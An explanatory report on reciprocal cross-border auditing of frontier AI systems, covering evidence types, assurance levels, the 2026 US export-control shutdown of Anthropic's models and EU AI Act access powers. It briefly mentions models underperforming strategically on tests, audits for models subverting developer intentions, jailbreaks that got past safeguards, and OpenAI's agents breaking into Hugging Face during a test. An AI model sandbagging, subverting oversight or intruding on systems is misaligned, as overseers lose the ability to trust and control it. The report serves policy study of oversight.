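# Reciprocal cross-border access for auditing frontier AI systems and training runs

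## What a cross-border AI audit needs to reach

Under reciprocal access, governments let each other's auditors examine frontier AI systems, and the records of how developers made them, on matching terms. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, together with the software around them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce them through training runs, which are computations that often last weeks or months and can take place in a data centre far from the company's head office. Customers all over the world use the resulting systems. A government worried about one of these systems may find that the developer, the computers and the records are all outside its territory.

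Some of the evidence an auditor wants is easy to send across a border, but someone has to visit a facility in person to get the rest.

### Evaluation, audit and levels of assurance

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give it a hundred hacking tasks and count the successes. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard. It may include evaluations, but the auditor also reads records, talks to staff and checks whether the company does what it has promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term verification, which means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as the reported amount of computation used in a training run.

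They want audits to cover the whole company because tests of a single component can mislead. A model might pass every test while its developer runs a version with fewer safeguards internally, or stores the model's files where they could be stolen. They also warn that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions still depend on the company's word. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's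 statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remove further assumptions, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues state that neither of these upper levels is feasible yet, for both technical and organisational reasons. This is a particular problem for cross-border audits because, although allies might settle for AAL-1 or AAL-2, a government that suspects a foreign company, or the state behind it, of lying wants the assurance that only AAL-4 would offer.

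### What each kind of evidence can establish

The easiest evidence to get is the model's own answers. An auditor with pre-release access (permission to test a model before customers get it) can send it questions and tasks from anywhere. If a tester gets the model to write a working attack, that proves the model can write one. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better tester might have succeeded, and Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems may sometimes perform badly for strategic reasons. Refusals can also hide what a model can do, so developers often give the US government's testing centre, CAISI, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

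An audit result also applies only to the version tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way to get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders had only the company's assurance that the fix worked.

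Final answers are a particularly poor guide to agents, AI systems that carry out long series of steps on their own. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, the researcher Sayash Kapoor says that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester will miss without the full record of its steps.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). The auditor can then look for signs of behaviour that did not appear in testing, or retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Goodfire, one of four outside groups now working with OpenAI, will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, an auditor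 cannot learn from the weights alone how the company uses the model, and researchers still have trouble predicting with confidence what a model will do from its internal patterns.

To examine a model's history, an auditor needs its training logs, training code, data inventories, saved versions and internal test results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, plans to examine. The claims are that training did not reward subversion of the developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Questioning the finished model could help with the second claim. The first and third are about the past, and an auditor can hardly judge them without training data, records of interventions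 and alerts from monitoring systems.

Auditors may receive more records than they can read themselves and end up trusting AI to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers had six days in total on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the volume of material led them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors also cannot tell from the files alone whether the company left some out.

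Even a modest document review can be useful. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The faults it identified included the small sample and the framing of a survey on how people used the model. This finding leaves open whether the risk itself was high or low.

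Chip-use records show how much computing took place, when, and on which machines. An auditor can compare them with a developer's stated training figure or search them for a large run that nobody declared. They contain little information about what a model learned. A visit to the data centre can confirm that the machines exist and that their number and power supply fit the logs, but an inspector cannot tell what the processors are computing by looking at them. Records and visits work best together because each offers a check on the other.

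Auditors also need access to staff, who know which test everyone worried about and which result never reached the report. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Employees may be mistaken, loyal or afraid, so a careful auditor treats what they say as a lead to follow up in the records.

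### A hypothetical case in three countries

This section names governments by their role in a cross-border audit. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer because the developer is based there. The host state is the country where the data centre or records are physically located, if it is not the home state. The reviewing state is the country whose authority or auditors seek access.

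Suppose a developer in California trains a model on chips in a third country, in a data centre run by a local company. An auditor working for a European authority wants to examine the model before release. The United States is the home state, the third country is the host state, and the auditor's own country is the reviewing state. The table shows who would likely hold each item and who could refuse access to it. Contracts and national laws vary, so a real case would differ in detail.

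| Evidence | Who holds it | Whose permission the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | The developer | The developer's, before release; afterwards any customer can ask, within the terms of use |
| Weights and activations | The developer, with copies on servers in the host state | The developer's; also the home state's if its export rules cover the material, and possibly the host state's |
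| Training records | The developer, perhaps in several countries | The developer's, subject to the law of each place where the records lie |
| Chip-use records | The data-centre operator and the developer | The operator's and the developer's, under their contract, subject to host-state law |
| The data centre | The operator | The operator's, usually the developer's as tenant, and the host state's for an official inspection |
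| Staff | Not held by anyone, though the developer employs them | The employee's; the developer's where confidentiality terms apply; the home state's for official questioning on its soil |

The developer has a say in nearly every row, so a cooperative developer can provide much of the access an audit needs. The auditor could run tests and read many of the documents from Europe, if US law allows the material to leave the country. The home government can also intervene where no law requires its consent, as Washington did when it asked for models to be withheld from AISI.

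The data centre is harder to reach. The operator's logs and the machines themselves are the evidence that depends least on the developer's word, but the European authority is least able to demand them. It may be able to threaten the developer's sales in Europe, but it has no comparable leverage over the operator or the host government. A two-way agreement between Europe and the United States would not change this unless the host state also joined.

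### How access works today

Actual access falls well short of that table. Most government access rests on voluntary agreements between a developer and an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST, its parent institute, said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government may take part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements, so every major US frontier developer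 was taking part. A developer could presumably leave, and CAISI itself had no permanent basis in law.

Its position has since become less stable. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. La Nación reported that it had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised the government's wider voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American test results would therefore have had little published information with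 which to assess them.

AISI depends on developers' cooperation too. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI-risk nonprofit, OpenAI stated that it worked with both the British and the American institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But this work is mostly evaluation, and the GPT-5.5 episode suggests how easily a developer can launch a model before that evaluation is finished.

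Private auditors have recently gained deeper access to AI companies. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord agreeing to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

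Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

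Evaluators' financial ties to developers also matter. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for this work, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to serve as another evaluator. Anthropic will pay for that evaluation directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions Accenture's tie to Anthropic alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

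OpenAI named its four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November. Depending on the project, they may see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. The conditions are tighter than Altman's promise implied. Apollo's six people have four months. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak with and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can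 ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The objection still seems fair, because these terms resemble a generous research visit more than employment, even though they let assessors learn far more than an outsider could from a customer account.

### How far any of this is reciprocal

The arrangements above are hardly reciprocal, because each is between a developer and a tester. Britain's AISI can examine an American model because an American company agrees to it, and that agreement doesn't commit either government to anything. The closest link between the governments is a partnership announced in April 2024 so that their institutes could work together, which FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* mentions. Cooperation between testers is useful, but it gives neither country a right to enter the other's companies or data centres.

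The United States has since gained a reason to be cautious. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it told the new centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The office that would naturally work with a foreign auditor would therefore also be expected to oppose foreign regulators.

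No binding agreement requiring states to admit each other's AI auditors appears in the public accounts of these programmes up to early December 2026. Governments could have signed one in confidence, but no developer or institute has publicly cited such a duty as the reason for its current access.

People disagree about what should come next. Some want the developer's home government to review a model first and decide what foreigners may see. Others want the regulator in each market where the product is sold to use its own legal powers to demand access. Supporters of mutual recognition want a review in one country to count in another, which would spare developers repeated, similar audits. Those most worried about rival powers, especially the United States and China, argue for mutual inspections under a treaty.

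## The view that the developer's home government should review first

The Trump administration holds that the US government should examine a new American model first and then decide which foreigners may see it. The administration has never presented this as a theory of auditing, and its reasoning appears mostly in statements officials made in 2026 while restricting particular models.

### Why a home government wants to go first

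Some of the newest models can find unknown weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. A bank could use such a model to find and fix weaknesses in its own network, while a hostile intelligence service could use it to break in through the same weaknesses. Supporters of home review therefore treat the model as a security asset that gives a head start to whoever has it first. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received new models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

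A head start matters because patching vulnerabilities takes time. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and officials were still working to speed up the patching, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If foreign testers learn what a model can do before the patching is finished, attackers could learn from a single leak where to look.

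Supporters can also argue that the home government is best placed to contain a leak. It has legal power over the developer and most of its staff, so it can order the company to close an account or switch a model off. Giving another government early access adds people who might leak something and who answer to laws the home government does not control.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a procedure for the US government to review models first. Developers may volunteer a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our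 disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026).

Even Anthropic, which those tools had affected, accepted part of the argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

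### The June shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a limited group (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and produce demonstration attack code, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

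Accounts conflict on how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Kessler later testified that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments.

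At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Spencer Fane, it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

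AISI and the US government had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The US government had therefore already seen the model that it stopped three days after release.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what criteria would restore access and who would decide.

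On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the first approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same month, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, as Spencer Fane notes.

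On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, announcing the decision in an X post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Both models became available again on 1 July. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither side has disclosed the detailed terms of those commitments.

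These events are well documented in public. Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, Lutnick announced the withdrawal himself, and Kessler answered questions about the decision in Congress. The danger is much less well documented because, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes, Commerce presented its evidence verbally.

### How access to a model became an export

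The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict what leaves the country, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, but it can act faster and more privately by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. BIS had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler said that the letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

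One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The four representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that section before it treated the two models as such a technology.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons, whereas a letter about a customer with ties to Chinese military intelligence would easily fit the section's wording. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models'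 reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats the release as an export to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

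The new and most doubtful step was to treat the use of a model as a release of it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, a change that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

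Commerce could reply that a model differs from ordinary software because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Enough access might therefore transfer much of the technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from one to its source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But that theory would support controlling the dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick had restricted the whole model.

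Whether auditors need a licence depends on what counts as an export. If sending a prompt is an export, a British tester in London needs an American licence for even the simplest evaluation, and so does a foreign member of an auditor's team in San Francisco. If the rules cover only the weights, foreigners can test a model's answers freely and need permission only for white-box access.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and asking the judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so the government can try the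 same theory again.

### The talks at Evian

The shutdown came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three unnamed diplomatic sources who said that leaders had discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. One source said that the partners could be countries or companies, and one said that no statement was expected.

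None of this produced an agreement. European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other executives, but the meeting was inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Ten days later, Lutnick called the American organisations on his list "trusted partners". After the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued with Project Glasswing, under which the company had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Union was still asking for access in July.

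The G7 idea would have done little for auditing, because it was meant to let partners use the models. A bank that can run Mythos on its own network learns where that network is weak, but it has no right to see how Anthropic trained the model or to check the company's safety claims.

### Britain loses its early look and gets it back

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the report relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. Politico attributed the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business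 Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not respond.

There is better evidence that AISI lacked access to one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

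Whether the White House request was the reason is less certain. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Bloomberg had reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. The senior official said the policy "with every new frontier model" had been for the US to review first. If so, Washington must have applied it loosely or quickly in some cases, because AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before launch.

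The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This time, however, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the outcome on the record. He said in a speech the next day that the government had worked with Washington to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

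AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards, so a real company might hold out longer, although AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI planned to run the exercise on other companies' models, but the published results do not show whether it received Mythos 5.1.

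The result supports both sides of the argument. If a model can break into a company network in an afternoon, a government would want to prepare before that becomes widely known. But a foreign institute built the exercise and published the warning, and it could do so only because it had access.

### Access that can disappear overnight

The main objection to home review is that nobody can build an audit regime on access that another government can withdraw without notice. RUSI draws this lesson from June, when allied users lost two frontier models in an evening. Losing access would hurt an auditor more than most customers, who can switch to another model for 18 days. An auditor examining one particular model would have to stop, and might come back to find that the developer had changed it.

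Commerce also published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls, so a foreign government could not tell whether its auditors would lose access because of a real danger or a political quarrel. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that Commerce acted for political reasons, but a foreign government had little published evidence to rule that out.

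The Center for Data Innovation warns that the episode could also make developers less open about vulnerabilities if they see openness answered with a recall. A developer that expects an audit finding to shut down its product has a reason to keep auditors away from such problems.

Supporters of home review can reply that June was an emergency and that allies would lose very little under the normal procedure. Suppose a developer has a model ready 40 days before launch. The US government takes up to 30 days to test it and begin repairs, and AISI has the last ten. Ten days is short, but AISI's experts needed only six hours to find their jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Allies would still see the model before the public did, and they might receive a version whose worst flaws the developer had already fixed.

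This is a fair answer for evaluations of finished models, if the home government keeps to the timetable. The executive order does not assure allies that it will. The order's 30-day review period ends on the release date, so if the US used all of it, AISI would have no time before release unless the developer finished early or delayed the launch. The June shutdown also happened after the US had reviewed the model before release, so an early review does not guarantee that access will last.

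Allies have networks to protect too. If American agencies need several weeks to repair their systems before a model spreads, British hospitals and European banks presumably need about as long, and a review that ends on launch day leaves them no time. The containment argument is also weaker for ordinary testing than for white-box access, because a tester who only sends prompts never holds the weights. Such a tester could still leak a jailbreak or misuse a version without safeguards, which is a reason to vet testers, limit their accounts, and perhaps let the home government start a few days earlier.

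Home review is less useful to an auditor examining a training run. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is due to last four months, and some of the evidence it needs comes from the period before a model is finished. A month's wait at the end would do such an auditor little harm, but a licence that an official could cancel during the work would do more.

Excluding allies also has a disadvantage for the home state. RUSI expects it to push them towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Washington would then be the first to review a smaller share of the models its allies use.

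A government could review first and still meet most of these objections if it fixed the length of the review, published its grounds for extending it and gave named foreign auditors a standing licence. In each of his letters, Lutnick instead reserved the right to change his mind.

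## The view that each market's regulator should use its own legal powers

Lutnick was free to change his mind because America's allies had no legal right to the models he restricted. The European Union has tried to give itself such a right through its AI Act. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe is subject to oversight by European officials, even if all its staff and computers are in the United States.

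### Why sellers should accept inspectors

A company that sells in a country has to meet that country's safety rules, and regulators there do not need its home government's permission to apply them. For example, American officials inspect Indian factories that make medicines for American patients, and a factory that turns them away can lose its American customers. Supporters of this view want to treat AI models the same way. If a model could help criminals attack a Spanish hospital, European officials have to protect that hospital, and they may want to run tests that American officials would not think of.

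A regulator's legal powers also still apply when a developer no longer wants to cooperate, because a company that refuses to comply risks a fine. The company benefits too, because it can read the rules in advance and challenge a penalty in court.

Lucilla Sioli directs the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In May 2026 she told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Her office had discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with the company but had not been able to test it.

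### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. This gives the Commission someone in the EU to send its demands to. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that this duty achieves little once anyone can freely download and copy a model.

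*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the technical documentation that the Act requires a developer to prepare, and any other information it needs to check the developer's compliance. An auditor could use this power to obtain training records, provided they bear on one of the Act's duties. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

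Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, but the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not need the Board's approval. The Office also needs one of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is that the information gathered under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, so the Office must request documents before it can use this ground. The second is that it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger on a European scale from one of the most capable models. One reason to open such an investigation is a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists, which requires at least a simple majority of the panel, according to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

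The Office may then choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Finally, the Commission sends a request for access with its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. It can use its own staff or outside experts for the evaluation, and it can ask for access through an interface or for the source code.

The Commission set out the details on 20 July in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation allows much deeper access than the phrase "source code" suggests. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted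 to employees of the provider". As written, the regulation goes further than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which excludes the model's architecture.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a developer that could read the test questions might prepare its model for them.

Outside experts must be independent of the developers. When the Commission appoints one, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff or resources. This could be awkward, because the people who know most about examining frontier models often learned it by working with the companies. Apollo Research, for example, would have to explain its work at OpenAI, although the rules do not ban such ties outright.

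If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission block a model's release before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary grounds to believe the developer has broken the Act.

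Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Commentators disagree about the maximum for refusing information or access. Christoph puts it at €7.5 million or 1%, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* apply the 3% figure. The higher figure seems more likely, since Article 92 cites the Article 101 fines for refusing access and gives no lower maximum. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

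### The first requests for information

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers under the Act, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

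On safety, the AI Office asked how developers secured their models, whether outside experts had evaluated them, and how the companies monitored them after release. It also questioned companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, and Article 91 does require developers to supply what the Commission asks for. However, Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI products, the Act lets a company ignore a "simple" request, although a misleading answer can still lead to a fine. The letters may therefore have had less legal force than Mondaq's description suggests.

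On 6 November, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic reported similar incidents, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had answered the earlier requests and that her staff were analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said a formal investigation was possible. No public account up to early December reports that the AI Office has begun an evaluation under Article 92.

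### How Europe got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave a preview to about 40 organisations, most of them American. Britain's AISI could test the model, but no EU body could. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Harry Law, who suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers and called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity". Schaefer also reported that the US government opposed wider access on security grounds.

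By mid-May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not tell a journalist whether it had formally asked for the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco that day to make their request.

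The trip seems to have helped. On 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access, but the two sides still had to settle the conditions, including how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic could see through the model, according to The Star's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos*. Then the US export directive stopped foreign access to Mythos 5. On 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

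On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was 101 days after the Commission had confirmed Anthropic's offer.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 12 June | 11 | Anthropic has offered access, but the terms are still open |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | US export controls apply to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June to 2 August | 33 | The controls are gone, but the Commission cannot yet enforce the AI Act against developers |
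| 2 August to 10 September | 39 | The Commission can demand access |

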